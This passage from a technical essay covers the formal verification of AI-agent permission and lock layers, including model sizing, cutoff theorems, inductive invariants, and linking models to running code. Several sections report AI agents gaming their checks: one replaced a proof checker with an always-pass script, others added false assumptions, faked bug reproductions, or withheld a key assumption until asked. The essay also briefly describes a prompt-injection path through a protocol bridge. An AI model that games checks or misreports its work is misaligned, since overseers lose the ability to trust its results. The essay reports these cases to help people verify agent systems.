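| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

The figures for Fable exclude runs that its provider's safety filter blocked. The agents had no way to discover 22 of the 36 changes without a notice, so the first column is weak evidence about their judgement. The second shows that strong models usually obey a revocation they know about. But a notice can arrive too late. Twelve of Qwen's 15 violations happened because it had requested the write together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it.

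In another test with LangChain, the approval or the data changed after the language model requested a write but before the write ran, and the model had no turn in between. All 28 such writes went through without valid authority. When the software rechecked the approval at the time of the write, it refused all 28.

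## Choosing the size of the model and proving more than it covers

The models so far have two agents and one or two records. Real deployments have more of both, and every addition multiplies the number of states. The engineer has to choose a model small enough to search completely, then work out what the result implies for larger systems.

### Why states multiply

Suppose each agent takes four steps and never has to wait for another. With *n* agents, the steps can interleave in (4*n*)! / (4!)<sup>*n*</sup> ways, because there are (4*n*)! arrangements of all the steps but each agent's four must stay in order. The number of positions grows much more slowly. It is at most 5<sup>*n*</sup>, because each agent has completed between zero and four steps.

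| Agents | Schedules | Combinations of positions | Combinations with ten data values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 25 | 25,000 |
| 3 | 34,650 | 125 | 1,250,000 |
| 4 | 63,063,000 | 625 | 62,500,000 |

Model checkers store states instead of schedules because what can happen next depends only on the current state. Learn TLA+'s *Using Temporal Properties* points out that if a thousand routes lead to one state, the checker needs to test an invariant there only once. Liveness properties also depend on the route, so checking them takes much longer.

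The last column assumes that the shared record and each agent's copy of it can hold any of ten values. This multiplies the number of states by ten for the record and by ten again for each agent. A permission that an administrator can switch on or off for each agent would multiply it by 2<sup>*n*</sup>. These figures are upper limits, since many combinations are unreachable. The counter model without a lock has 13 reachable states with two agents and 84 with three.

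### Reducing the search, and what a reduction can hide

If all agents follow the same rules, swapping their names turns one possible run into another. The checker then needs to explore only one of the two states "A holds 0, B is ready" and "B holds 0, A is ready". Using this symmetry reduces the counter model from 13 states to 8 with two agents, and from 84 to 22 with three. Loncaric explains in *Practical TLA+ for Concurrent and Distributed Systems* that the engineer declares which names are interchangeable, and TLC converts each state it reaches to a single representative.

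The savings from symmetry grow quickly, but so does the work of comparing permutations. *An introduction to symmetry in TLA+* (Vanlightly, 2024) describes a model in which six nodes each have their own counter. Symmetry reduced it from 15,625 states to 210. TLC took five minutes to start and then about one second to finish, whereas the search without symmetry took 20 seconds. Declaring only the nodes interchangeable would have saved nothing, because each node was tied to a counter. The same applies to agents that each have a private record or credential.

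Symmetry can hide faults if the agents differ in some way that the state doesn't show. Suppose the rules let only A write, but the engineer declares A and B interchangeable. TLC may treat "A has the lock" and "B has the lock" as the same state, explore only the second, and never reach A's write. Symmetry is also unsuitable for checking liveness properties. Jay P.'s *Temporal prop is violated, but error-trace doesn't show it* quotes a warning in the TLA+ tool documentation that TLC may then miss errors or report errors that don't exist.

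Partial-order reduction skips redundant orderings. If A writes one record and B writes another, both orders lead to the same state, so the checker can explore just one. With three independent steps, exploring one order instead of all six cuts the number of states visited from eight to four. SPIN has this reduction built in. TLC does not, but engineers can get some of the benefit by merging steps under Lamport and Schneider's rule.

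Steps may look independent when they are not. For example, emails to two different people use up the same quota. The property may also depend on the order of the steps. If an audit entry must come before a payment, a checker that tries only that order will miss violations. *A Detailed Account of The Inconsistent Labelling Problem of Stutter-Preserving Partial-Order Reduction* (2020) describes an error in the theory that went unnoticed for many years and was not the first. It seems to have done little practical harm, because most tools use a more cautious approximation of the faulty condition.

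The same principle can shorten a proof. In the method from *Scenario Proofs for Verification of Distributed Protocols* (2026), the engineer describes a set of representative runs and proves that every possible run is a reordering of one of them. The engineer then needs to prove safety only for the representatives, and can reuse the reordering proof for other safety properties.

Data abstraction replaces detailed values with a few categories, as the trip-date model did with its two dates. A sound abstraction may add behaviour but must not remove any. Suppose a model records an email quota only as "some left" or "none left". Sending an email when some are left may lead to either value, so the model has to allow both. The checker may then raise a false alarm by reporting a run in which agents send emails forever. If the engineer instead keeps the quota at "some left" after every email, the model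 never reaches the point where the monitor should refuse one, and the checker misses any fault there.

Engineers can also simplify a model's steps too much. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) reports six severe bugs in ZooKeeper, a service that other systems use for coordination. Five of them appeared only in models that split certain operations into smaller steps than the original specification did. The researchers kept the search manageable by simplifying other parts of the system, and TLC found each bug in less than two minutes.

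Message queues need a limit if agents can send faster than others receive. A state constraint can set this limit by stopping TLC from continuing from any state beyond it. Vanlightly (2023) says in *The importance of liveness properties (with TLA+ Part 2)* that this keeps the limit out of the specification but can prevent liveness checks from running, because they need infinite runs. A low limit can also hide retry faults. If a queue holds only one message, a request and its retry can never be in it together, so the checker misses every failure in which both arrive.

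### What a result for two agents says about three

A violation found in a small model is usually possible in larger systems too. Khan points out that each of the four anomalies in agents' shared memory involves a small, fixed number of operations. If a two-agent run shows one of these anomalies, any larger system can therefore produce the same run while its extra agents do nothing.

This argument fails if the extra agents can't stay idle, for instance because every agent must vote before anyone can act. It can also fail for some properties. If two agents are waiting for each other, a third may still be able to work, so a check for total deadlock could find nothing in the larger system.

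A clean result for a small model may not hold for a larger one. Suppose agents share a quota of two emails, each agent sends at most one, and the monitor checks the quota in one step and records the use in another. A model with two agents passes because they can never exceed the quota. With three agents, all three can pass the check before the monitor records any use, and together they send three emails.

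Checks on small models have missed errors in practice. Scythe, the program in *Efficient Synthesis of Symbolic Distributed Protocols by Sketching* (2024), completes partly written protocols and uses a model checker to test them. For a protocol that changes the membership of a group of servers, it produced a solution that was correct for up to three nodes but incorrect for four or more. This surprised the researchers, who added a final check with more nodes. *TLAPS-Bench* reports that a MongoDB specification let one transaction use two routers with different read timestamps, which violated snapshot isolation. Model checking had missed the error because the model had only one router.

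Khan's largest complete search covered two agents, one memory cell and at most three operations in a model of CodeCRDT, the system that merges concurrent edits. TLC visited 9,348,770 distinct states in 38 seconds and found no violation of the property under test. Khan then tried three agents, with limits of six and nine operations. Both searches exceeded 150 million states without finding a violation, but neither finished within ten minutes. As Khan acknowledges, these searches give some confidence but prove nothing about three agents in general. An unfinished breadth-first search rules out violations only up to the number of steps it has fully explored.

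Finding a fault took far less work. At all three sizes, TLC found a stale generation in the CodeCRDT model after visiting between 2,997 and 6,126 states. The number of agents is also only a rough guide to how long a search takes, since the seven-agent searches in *TraceFix* were quick.

### The small-scope hypothesis

Engineers often justify small models by the small-scope hypothesis, which holds that most design errors show up in small instances. The best-known evidence comes from *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, in which Yuan, Luo and colleagues studied 198 user-reported failures in five systems, including Cassandra and Redis. According to *MET* (2022), three or fewer processes were enough to trigger 98% of them. *Learning from mistakes*, a study of concurrency bugs, found that fixing the order of at most four memory accesses reliably triggered about 92% of the bugs.

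*Specula*, which generates models from existing code, found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 200 of them through model checking. Breadth-first search within bounded models found 187 of those 200. This shows that small models are worth checking, but it is weak evidence that few bugs appear only at large scale, because a bounded search can find only bugs that occur within its bounds. The failure study has a milder form of the same problem, since users may not report failures that need dozens of machines, and developers may not be able to diagnose them. Neither study of reported bugs covered AI agents.

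The hypothesis also doesn't justify every small model. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), a design for enforcing rules on AI agents, cites it to support a single-agent model, while acknowledging that the model leaves out concurrent actions by several agents. A race between agents requires at least two of them, so it can't occur in this model, even if such races are common.

A better way to choose the bounds is to work out the smallest model in which each possible fault can occur. A lost update needs two agents, a deadlock over lock order needs two agents and two records, and exceeding a quota of *k* emails when each agent sends one needs *k* + 1 agents. The engineer can then raise one bound at a time until the search takes too long. The ZooKeeper researchers raised the limit on crashes this way, from one to three, which also kept the counterexamples short.

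### Limits on automatic checks for every size

Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no single method can verify every system at every size. The proof is in "Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems", a three-page article that Apt recalls in *Two three pages papers* (2012).

In *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues describe the usual form of such a proof. The processes simulate a simple computer that has two counters and is as powerful as a Turing machine. One process runs the computer's program, and *n* others jointly store the counters' values, up to a limit of *n*, which is enough for the first *n* steps. The program halts if and only if some number of processes is enough to reach the halting state. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a program halts, so none can check every size. For the same reason,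 none can decide whether an arbitrary right leaks.

Locks alone can cause this problem. *Model-checking parametric lock-sharing systems against regular constraints* (Mascle, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2023) studies processes that can start other processes and create new locks, much as some agents start other agents. No algorithm can verify all such systems, even if each process has finitely many states and uses at most four locks. Verification becomes decidable if every process releases its locks in the reverse of the order it took them. A lock layer for agents could enforce this by refusing to release locks in any other order. The result covers deadlocks and some liveness properties but not lost updates, because the processes share no data.

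For some restricted systems, checking a few sizes is enough. A cutoff is a number *c* such that any property that holds for all sizes up to *c* holds for every size. Bloem and colleagues give several examples:

| System | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| Processes in a ring pass on a token that carries no data | 2 to 5, depending on the property |
| A process may need some other process to be in a certain position | *q* + 2 |
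| A process may need all the others to be in certain positions | 2*q* + 1 |

Here *q* is the number of positions that one process can have. The last cutoff also requires that processes can stay in their starting position without blocking any others. A simple lock that lets an agent enter only while all the others are idle or waiting meets these conditions. Each agent has three possible positions (idle, waiting and inside), so checking up to seven agents covers any number of agents. Seven agents have at most 3<sup>7</sup>, or 2,187, combinations of positions. *Analyzing Guarded Protocols* (Jacobs and Sakr, 2017) gives cutoffs that depend instead on the number of different entry conditions, which is often much smaller than the number of positions.

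Small changes to a system can make these theorems inapplicable. If the token in the ring carries data, or a protocol uses both kinds of condition in the table, the general question is undecidable again. Every individual system still has a cutoff for every safety property. Either the property fails at some smallest size, which serves as the cutoff, or it never fails and any number will do. But the cutoff may be unknown, and it can be surprisingly large. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) gives a small example in which a process can reach a certain state only if there are at least 16 processes.

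### An inductive invariant for the lock

Most models of agents' locks and permissions contain growing counters, tokens or version numbers, so these cutoff theorems don't apply. An inductive invariant, a property that no step can make false from any state where it holds, can still cover any number of agents.

In the counter model with a lock, an agent is inside the critical section from the time it takes the lock until it releases it:

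```
Inside(a) == pc[a] \in {"read", "write", "release"}
Mutex     == \A a, b \in Agents :
               (Inside(a) /\ Inside(b)) => a = b
Inv       == \A a \in Agents : Inside(a) => lock = a
```

`Mutex` is the property that two different agents are never inside together. It holds in every reachable state, but not every step preserves it. For example, `Mutex` is true in a state where only A is inside and `lock` is `none`, but B can then take the lock and enter, which makes `Mutex` false. The system never reaches that first state, but `Mutex` alone doesn't rule it out.

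`Inv` does, because it says that any agent inside is the recorded lock holder. At the start, nobody is inside, so `Inv` is true. The remaining steps are easy to check:

| Step | Why `Inv` stays true |
|---|---|
| `Acquire(a)` | The lock was free, so by `Inv` nobody was inside. Now only `a` is inside, and `a` holds the lock. |
| `Read(a)`, `Write(a)` | The same agent stays inside, and the lock doesn't change. |
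| `Release(a)` | Since `a` was inside, `a` held the lock, so by `Inv` nobody else was inside. Now nobody is. |

`Inv` implies `Mutex`, because if A and B are both inside, `lock` equals both A and B, so they are the same agent. This argument holds for any number of agents because it doesn't depend on how many there are.

Two more conditions extend the proof to show that no updates are lost: an agent that is about to write has a copy equal to `x`, and `x` equals the number of agents that have written. Each write then raises `x` by exactly one. No other agent can be about to write with an older copy, because `Inv` allows only one agent inside. So when all *n* agents have finished, `x` equals *n*.

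With leases, the proof fails at `Expire`, which frees the lock while its holder is still inside. The same step allowed the late write in the earlier counterexample. A proof can also fail without a real fault if the invariant is too weak, as `Mutex` was. TLC can help find weak invariants if the engineer uses the proposed invariant as the starting condition and limits the data values. Starting from `Mutex`, TLC would find B's entry in one step.

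Bounded checks remain useful alongside a general proof. *Reasoning about identifier spaces* (2016) combines the two for Chord, a protocol that arranges computers in a ring to store data. An informal proof covers networks of any size and explains why the protocol works. A bounded check in Alloy guards against human error in that proof, and an earlier bounded check indicated which theorems were likely to be true.

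### Proofs written by AI agents

Finding inductive invariants used to require a specialist. In May 2026, *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* described proving its own design for any size as several months of work. *TLAPS-Bench*, from November 2026, measures how much of this work AI agents can do. It contains 265 properties from 95 TLA+ specifications of real systems and protocols. The agents receive only the specification and the property, and have to find the invariants and intermediate steps themselves.

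The researchers tested four language models on 70 of the harder properties, with three attempts at each. The results below are for the highest reasoning setting, and the cost covers all attempts.

| Language model | Properties proved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 of 70 (44.3%) | $329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 of 70 (42.9%) | $1,086 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 of 70 (21.4%) | $5,602 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 of 70 (10.0%) | $31 |

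These figures understate what the agents can do with a typical lock. The researchers remove properties from the active set once they become too easy, and most of the other 195 are outside it because AI agents have already proved them. That group includes properties of several classic mutual exclusion algorithms, a ticket lock and a readers–writers lock. The agents also proved properties that had no earlier proof, including all those of several protocols that databases use to log changes before applying them.

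Large specifications remain difficult. GPT-6.1 Sol proved that the version of the Raft protocol in etcd never has two leaders in the same term, but could not prove that committed entries are durable. No model proved serializability for a stronger form of snapshot isolation meant to prevent write skew. GPT-6 Astra found a promising argument, in which a number increases along every arrow of the dependency graph, so the graph cannot contain a cycle. It then gave the whole remaining step to an automatic solver. The solver could not complete the step, but the model kept resubmitting it without dividing it up.

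Of the 2,068 failed attempts across all models and settings, 1,455 were incomplete proofs, often because the invariant was too weak. In another 537, the agent passed an entire property to the solver. Choosing the right invariant mattered more than effort. For ZooKeeper, Terra wrote about 13,000 lines but proved neither of two properties about leaders. Astra proved both by treating recorded votes and acknowledgements still in transit as the same kind of support for a leader.

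Some agents cheated. One added a false assumption, from which any statement can be proved. Another relied on an intermediate result whose proof it had left out, and a third replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. The test software now keeps the specification and the properties read-only, requires a proof of every intermediate result, and rechecks each submission with clean tools in a new environment. Anyone who accepts a proof from an AI agent needs similar precautions, because the agent's report that the checker passed is not enough.

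## Tying the model to the running code

A model checker examines a model, but agents send their requests to running code, which can differ from the model. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) describes a flaw of this kind in the OPNsense firewall in 2019. The firewall's access rules were correct, so a solver analysing them would have found nothing wrong, but the code that applied them accepted any address that contained a permitted path anywhere in it. A user could open the user-management page by adding `?api/core/menu` to the end of its address.

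As before, let *M* be the set of runs the model allows. Let *C* be the set of runs the code can produce, described with the model's variables. The model's safety results carry over to the code if *C* is a subset of *M*, but they don't cover runs outside *M*. TraceFix's monitor allowed such runs because it did not enforce the order of the agents' steps.

Engineers have several ways to compare *C* with *M*, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

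| Method | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review | A person sees no difference between the code and the model | Differences that the person overlooks |
| Replaying counterexamples | The code can fail in the same way as the model | Faults in anything the model leaves out |
| Checking recorded runs | The model allows what the code did in those runs | Anything the code did not do while someone was recording |
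| Randomized comparison | The code and the model give the same answers to millions of generated inputs | Inputs that the generator rarely or never produces |
| Refinement proof | Every run of the code is a run of the model | Mistakes in the assumptions, such as a wrong description of the hardware |
| Generating the code from a proved specification | The code follows the specification for every input | Mistakes in the generator, or in hand-written code around the generated part |

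### Review

*SysMoBench* prints the code of a lock from the operating system Asterinas beside a TLA+ model of it. In the code, a thread takes the lock with one indivisible operation, which changes a stored value from "false" to "true" and fails if the value is already "true". The model's `Acquire` step does the same. The model lets only the lock's holder release it, while the code's release function stores "false" without checking which thread called it. The two still agree, because the code gives each thread that takes the lock a guard object and releases the lock when the program discards that object. A reviewer has to notice this, as well as any later change that lets other code call the release function.

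A model is easier to review if every part of it has a stated origin. For its model of the Model Context Protocol, *AgentRFC* extracts 37 requirements from eight documents and records where each came from and whether it was mandatory. Every step and invariant in the model traces back to a requirement, a stated assumption, an attacker's ability or one of the paper's own security principles. People still have to interpret the documents and can misread them.

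### Replaying counterexamples on live software

*AgentRFC*, from March 2026, covers five protocols, including the Model Context Protocol and A2A, which agents use to pass tasks to each other. One of its 11 invariants requires that closing a session revokes its credentials, and another requires that an agent never pass on a permission it does not have. TLC found 33 violations across the five protocols.

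Each test of a counterexample uses an adapter to translate the model's steps into real requests, such as starting a session or calling a tool, and checks the same invariant on the live software. The researchers ran 42 such tests on the reference software for two protocols and on official servers. They have not published the individual results because some are still going through coordinated disclosure, so it is unclear how many of the 33 violations the tests confirmed.

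Not all 33 violations are bugs, either. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to clean up tool output, but its reference software doesn't, which clearly departs from the standard. A2A sets no limit on the permissions an agent may pass on, so software that violates that invariant still follows the protocol. *AgentRFC* labels these cases differently and suggests reporting the second kind as a feature request.

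The researchers also modeled five combinations in which a bridge connects two protocols or two servers, and TLC found violations of 20 of the 21 invariants. In one, a tool's output contains an injected instruction, the bridge passes it on, and an agent on the other side delegates more than it was allowed to. A lock layer and a permission layer that each work correctly alone can leave a similar gap when combined. No protocol specifies how a bridge should behave, so these results depend on the researchers' assumptions about the bridge.

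Replaying counterexamples is good at filtering out false alarms, but it can't reveal faults that the model leaves out, because TLC produces no counterexamples for them.

### Checking recorded runs

In trace validation, engineers add statements to the code that log each important operation and the values of the variables afterwards. TLC then looks for a run of the model that matches the log, one entry at a time. The following log comes from an imaginary implementation of the counter with a lock.

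| Entry | Operation | Lock | x | Matching step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A takes the lock | A | 0 | `Acquire("A")` |
| 2 | A reads | A | 0 | `Read("A")` |
| 3 | A writes | A | 1 | `Write("A")` |
| 4 | A releases the lock | free | 1 | `Release("A")` |
| 5 | B takes the lock | B | 1 | `Acquire("B")` |
| 6 | B reads | B | 1 | `Read("B")` |
| 7 | A writes | B | 1 | none |

The log doesn't include `pc`, but TLC can work it out from the earlier steps. After entry 4, `pc["A"]` is "done", but `Write("A")` is possible only when it is "write", so the model has no step for entry 7. The mismatch occurred because the network delivered A's write request twice.

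The second copy of the request does no harm in this run because the counter was already 1. B then writes 2, and a test of the final value passes. But if the second copy had arrived after B's write, B's update would have been lost, as with a late retry. The engineer can make the store reject duplicate requests or add a step for them to the model. With that step added, TLC finds the lost update.

The log must name each operation. If it contained only the lock and the counter, entry 7 would look like a step that changes nothing, which TLA+ allows. If the log splits an operation that the model treats as one step, the check can fail even though the code is correct. When several threads run at once, it may also be unclear which operation came first, so *Specula* records an interval for each operation and lets the checker look for any order that fits.

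### Extracting models from code

*Specula*, a system published in July 2026, uses AI coding agents for the whole process. The agents read a program's code, documentation and bug history, write invariants and a TLA+ model, and add the logging statements. If a recorded run doesn't match the model, they repair the model or the logging. TLC then checks the model, and the agents try to reproduce each violation in the real program.

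Agents sometimes repair a model just enough to make it match the recorded runs. One did this with Kudu, a data store whose servers each keep a copy of a shared log. The agent changed the model to let a server overwrite the end of its copy whenever a message arrived, and every recorded run then matched. But TLC found that in this model a delayed message could erase an entry the servers had already committed. The real code overwrites entries only if they conflict with the message.

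As with data abstraction, extra runs in the model cause only false alarms, while missing runs can hide faults. *Specula* therefore checks the model against recorded runs of the code to find missing behaviour, and against invariants to find behaviour the model should not allow.

Even so, only 47.5% of the violations that *Specula* tried to reproduce were real bugs, while 48.8% came from mistakes in the model or the invariants. Matching recorded runs is thus a fairly weak test of a model, and *Specula* keeps false alarms out of the final reports by reproducing each violation. The agents may add pauses to force a particular order of events, but they may not put the program directly into a bad state. In this way they reproduced a deadlock that had been in GCC's library for parallel programs for at least five years.

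Of the 249 bugs that *Specula* found, 207 were new. The researchers reported 89 to developers, who have so far confirmed 68. In the 14 systems checked with the latest version, the agents reproduced all 136 reported bugs. *Specula* counts this as no false positives, but reproducing a violation shows only that the program can behave that way. Whether the behaviour is a bug depends on the invariant. For example, MongoDB can be configured to report an entry as committed before it reaches permanent storage. This would violate a textbook invariant, but the project's history shows that the developers chose this behaviour to make writes faster.

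### What language models got wrong, and what has improved

In 2025, language models could model a simple lock but not a large system. *SysMoBench* tested four of them on 11 systems. All four wrote runnable models of the Asterinas lock, but only Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a model of etcd's version of the Raft protocol that was good enough to compare with recorded runs. The table compares its scores with results from 2026.

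| | Valid syntax | Runs without errors | Matches recorded runs | Satisfies invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, etcd | 100% | 25% | 7.7% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 translating statement by statement, etcd | 100% | 67% | 15.4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as a plain coding agent, five other systems | 100% | 79% | 70% | 84% |
| *Specula* with Claude Opus 4.8, the same five systems | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

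The improvement is large, although the figures don't measure progress exactly because the systems differ between the two years. The language models of 2025 often wrote mathematical symbols that TLA+ tools don't accept, mixed in Python, or imitated well-known textbook models instead of describing the code they were given. By 2026, syntax was no longer a problem for the strongest agents. Giving the plain agent the official TLA+ tools raised its overall score only from 81% to 82%. Comparing the TLA+ model with the running program and repairing the model produced a larger gain.

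Progress on liveness is less certain. The 2025 models violated 8.3% of the safety properties but 41.9% of the liveness properties, often because they left out fairness conditions. Only 0.9% of the invariants that *Specula* wrote for its 48 systems were liveness properties, so its results are weak evidence that this problem has been solved.

Results also depend heavily on the language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Specula* found 10 of the 62 bugs it found with Opus 4.8 in the same five systems. In six cases, the weaker model faked a reproduction by putting the program into an illegal state. Older open-weight models had trouble even with short programs. *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 400 small Python programs. The best produced a formal model that TLC could run for 66% of the programs within three attempts.

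### Testing Cedar's engine against its model

A permission engine that keeps no memory between requests is easier to compare with its model than a lock layer is, because the same rules, data and request should always produce the same answer, whatever the order of events. Cedar's developers use this to test their Rust engine against the Lean model. *How We Built Cedar* describes a program that generates millions of combinations of rules, data and requests, runs both versions on them, and reports any difference.

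In purely random inputs, most rules would refer to users or attributes that don't exist, so the generator first creates data types, then data that fits them, and then rules and requests about that data. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were simply "true" or "false", which tests very little. A new generator lowered that share to 9.7%.

Random testing found 21 bugs. Ten came from comparing the Rust code with the Lean model, and 11 came from testing the Rust code alone, such as checking that printing a rule and reading it back gives the same rule. In one case, the Rust code accepted a form of internet address that the Lean model didn't. In another, the mistake was in the Lean model, which rejected a valid address.

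The tests also missed bugs. The engine handled the `in` operator incorrectly, but the generator never produced an input that exposed the error. Rules use this operator to test whether a user belongs to a group, so a mistake there could stop a forbid rule from matching. The generator also produced only well-formed rules, so the tests never included the malformed ones that crashed the program. Testing was unlikely to find an endless loop in Cedar's validator because triggering it required a very unusual input. The developers found the loop when they tried to prove that the validator always finishes, and they found three more bugs while proving that it catches type errors.

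### Refinement proofs

A refinement proof replaces samples with an argument about every run. The engineer defines a function *f* that translates each state of the code into a state of the model, and proves two things. Every starting state of the code must translate into a starting state of the model, and for every step of the code from *s* to *s*′,

*f*(*s*) → *f*(*s*′) is a step of the model, or *f*(*s*) = *f*(*s*′)

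By induction, every run of the code then translates into a run of the model.

Suppose a data store compares a fencing token with `high` in one instruction and writes the record in the next, while the model does both in a single `Write` step. The comparison changes nothing in the model, so *f* gives the same state before and after it. The second instruction has to match `Write`, which requires the token to still be at least `high`. The engineer must prove that no other thread can raise `high` above the token between the two instructions. If another thread can, the code has a race and the proof fails at the second instruction.

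Khan's proofs for the runtimes that prevent stale generation use this method. The method covers only safety, because a program that never does anything also satisfies the condition.

### Generated code for access rules

In September 2026, Iammongkol and colleagues presented a design that turns the permission check into a check of a data format, so they don't have to write a separate engine. Software packs the request, the user's session and eight rules into a 75-byte block, which is valid only if the rules allow the request. EverParse generates the C program that checks the block, and the solver Z3 proves that the program accepts exactly the blocks that meet the stated conditions.

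The decision combines a limit on the number of requests with the eight rules:

accept = (*c*′ < 50) ∧ (rule 1 matches ∨ … ∨ rule 8 matches)

Here *c*′ is the number of requests in the current minute, including this one. A rule matches if it names the same path, covers the method, requires no higher role than the user has, and requires only capabilities that the session has. Because the proof covers every possible block, administrators can change the contents of the rules without a new proof. Adding a path requires running the tools again, which takes about 19 seconds. New kinds of condition need new proofs.

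Two links in the chain are weaker than the rest. Nobody has proved that the hand-written code copies the values into the block correctly, and a value in the wrong position would make the proved program check the wrong request. The proof that the conditions on the bytes match the decision rule exists only on paper, and it contains a mismatch. The rule counts the current request, but Iammongkol and colleagues define the block as holding the count before that request. The rule therefore refuses the 50th request in a minute, while the conditions on the block accept it. The running code may store the updated count, which would solve the problem, but a proof checker would have forced the researchers to resolve the mismatch.

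| | Cedar | Generated C |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the code follows the specification | Agreement on millions of random inputs | Proof for every block of bytes, with the two weak links above |
| What rules can express | Groups, attributes and text patterns | Exact paths, three levels of role and 16 capabilities |
| Number of rules | No fixed limit | Eight |
| Typical decision time | 4 to 11 microseconds | At most 17 nanoseconds |

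Both times are negligible beside a generation phase, though they come from different machines and different kinds of rules. The limits on the rules matter more. Z3 ran out of memory when checking 32 rules at once. Splitting the rules into groups of eight allowed it to handle 512, enough for all 420 paths in OPNsense, but the researchers did not deploy that version. The design would suit an agent with a few fixed tools and simple permissions. It could not express most rules about a tool's arguments, such as a limit on the size of a refund.

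Cedar's developers decided against deploying C code generated from their Lean model because few programmers know Lean, faults in generated code are hard to trace, and a bug in Lean's compiler could create a security hole. They also judged in 2024 that the tools for proving Rust programs correct could not yet handle a project like theirs.

### Proving an operating system

Generated C code still depends on the compiler and the operating system. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, showed that AI agents can help verify these lower layers too. They verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system whose 6,657-line kernel runs on several processor cores at once and uses many locks. The proof covers the compiled program byte by byte, so it doesn't depend on the compiler.

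The main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages, whatever the order of events on the cores. The theorem also covers power failures. Users can run unverified programs in a sandbox. The proof assumes nothing about what these programs do, much as a model of a lock layer assumes nothing about what an agent does. A sandboxed program still can't corrupt the kernel, and it can change only files that were already open when it started.

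The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions to Claude. The agents wrote almost 1.3 million lines of definitions and proofs, which the proof checker Rocq verified. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the main abstractions themselves, because the agents were poor at designing them and at deciding which part of the program should own which shared data.

The proof exposed ten bugs in the kernel, several of them in its locking. Two parts of the kernel, each correct alone, wrote to the same serial port without a common lock and could together overflow the port's buffer. The proofs of the two parts could not be combined, because both assumed exclusive control of the port.

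The theorem still has limits:

- It is a safety property, so a system that printed nothing would satisfy it. It also doesn't show that one process can't learn another's secrets.
- It relies on Rocq, on the script that converts the compiled kernel into Rocq data, and on a formal description of the RISC-V processor, memory and devices.
- It assumes that processors keep writes to memory in order, which not all RISC-V processors do.

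The hardware description is also a model, and it may not match the actual hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 short programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and tried to show that their model allowed each result. They found 35 discrepancies. One of the more serious was that the model's disk handled requests in order, while the emulator's disk could reorder them. They corrected the model and repaired the proofs.

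Rocq accepts any theorem with a valid proof, so a person also has to read what the theorem states. An agent that couldn't complete a proof once changed the kernel's code and added an assumption that hid a bug. Another theorem, meant to show that files survive a crash, assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. The agents had noted this in a long design document, but they mentioned it only when Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked whether the project was finished. Not counting the description of the processor, the final theorem about the screen rests on 4,627 lines of definitions, which is far less to read than the proof.

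### Keeping the model and the code together

Each of these results applies to one version of the software. *AgentRFC* describes its findings as evidence about particular versions of protocols that change quickly. Any later change to the code, the rules or the protocol can create a run outside *M*, so engineers have to repeat the checks.

How often developers can check the code against the model depends on how much time and money each check takes. Cedar's developers run each random test for six hours every day. They also save a small set of useful inputs from these runs and test every proposed change on them, which has caught bugs in new features before the daily run would have. A full run of *Specula* takes a median of 3.7 hours and $57 per system, which is practical for each release but perhaps not for each change.

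Proofs used to be the hardest part to maintain. Almost any change to xv6 moves parts of the compiled program to new addresses and breaks proofs that mention the old ones. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times during the project. For the 25 updates they could measure, agents took a median of 35 minutes to repair the proofs. The slowest repair took 12.2 hours because the new code added a check and the specification had to change as well.

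A proof or a randomized comparison usually exposes a difference between code and model, either as a failed proof or as two different answers. Checking recorded runs is less reliable. If a developer adds a tool that changes the counter without logging it, the check will still catch the change at the next entry if the log includes the counter's value, because no step of the model could produce the jump, but it will pass if the log contains only the names of the operations.

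## Judging a claim that an agent system has been verified

When a supplier or engineering team says it has verified an agent system, someone else has to decide whether to rely on the result, usually without repeating the work. The questions below start with the proof and progress to the running system. A reviewer who gets no clear answer to the first three can stop there, because they can't tell what has been proved.

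| Question | Evidence that answers it | Sign of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which property? | The exact formula or rule, with a plain translation | "The agent is safe" |
| 2. Which model and bounds? | The model's files, its limits, and a record that the search finished | No stated limits, or timeouts counted as passes |
| 3. What may the agent do in the model? | A step that lets it propose any call, with any arguments, at any time | "The agent follows its instructions" |
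| 4. Does every path to the data pass through the permission layer? | A list of every account that can reach the data, and failed attempts to get around the check | A diagram of the agent's official tools |
| 5. Are the check and the action one step? | The transaction that contains both, or a model in which permissions can change between them | "We check just before acting" |
| 6. Where do the facts in each decision come from? | For each fact, who writes it and who could alter it | The agent supplies them |
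| 7. What ties the code to the model? | Recorded runs, randomized comparison or a refinement proof, for the version in use | A model of the design only, or results for an old version |
| 8. What is in the trusted base? | A list of unproved software, hardware and assumptions | "It's mathematically proved" |
| 9. Does a deliberately broken version fail the check? | The counterexample from the broken version | Nobody has ever seen the check fail |

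### The property, the model and the agent

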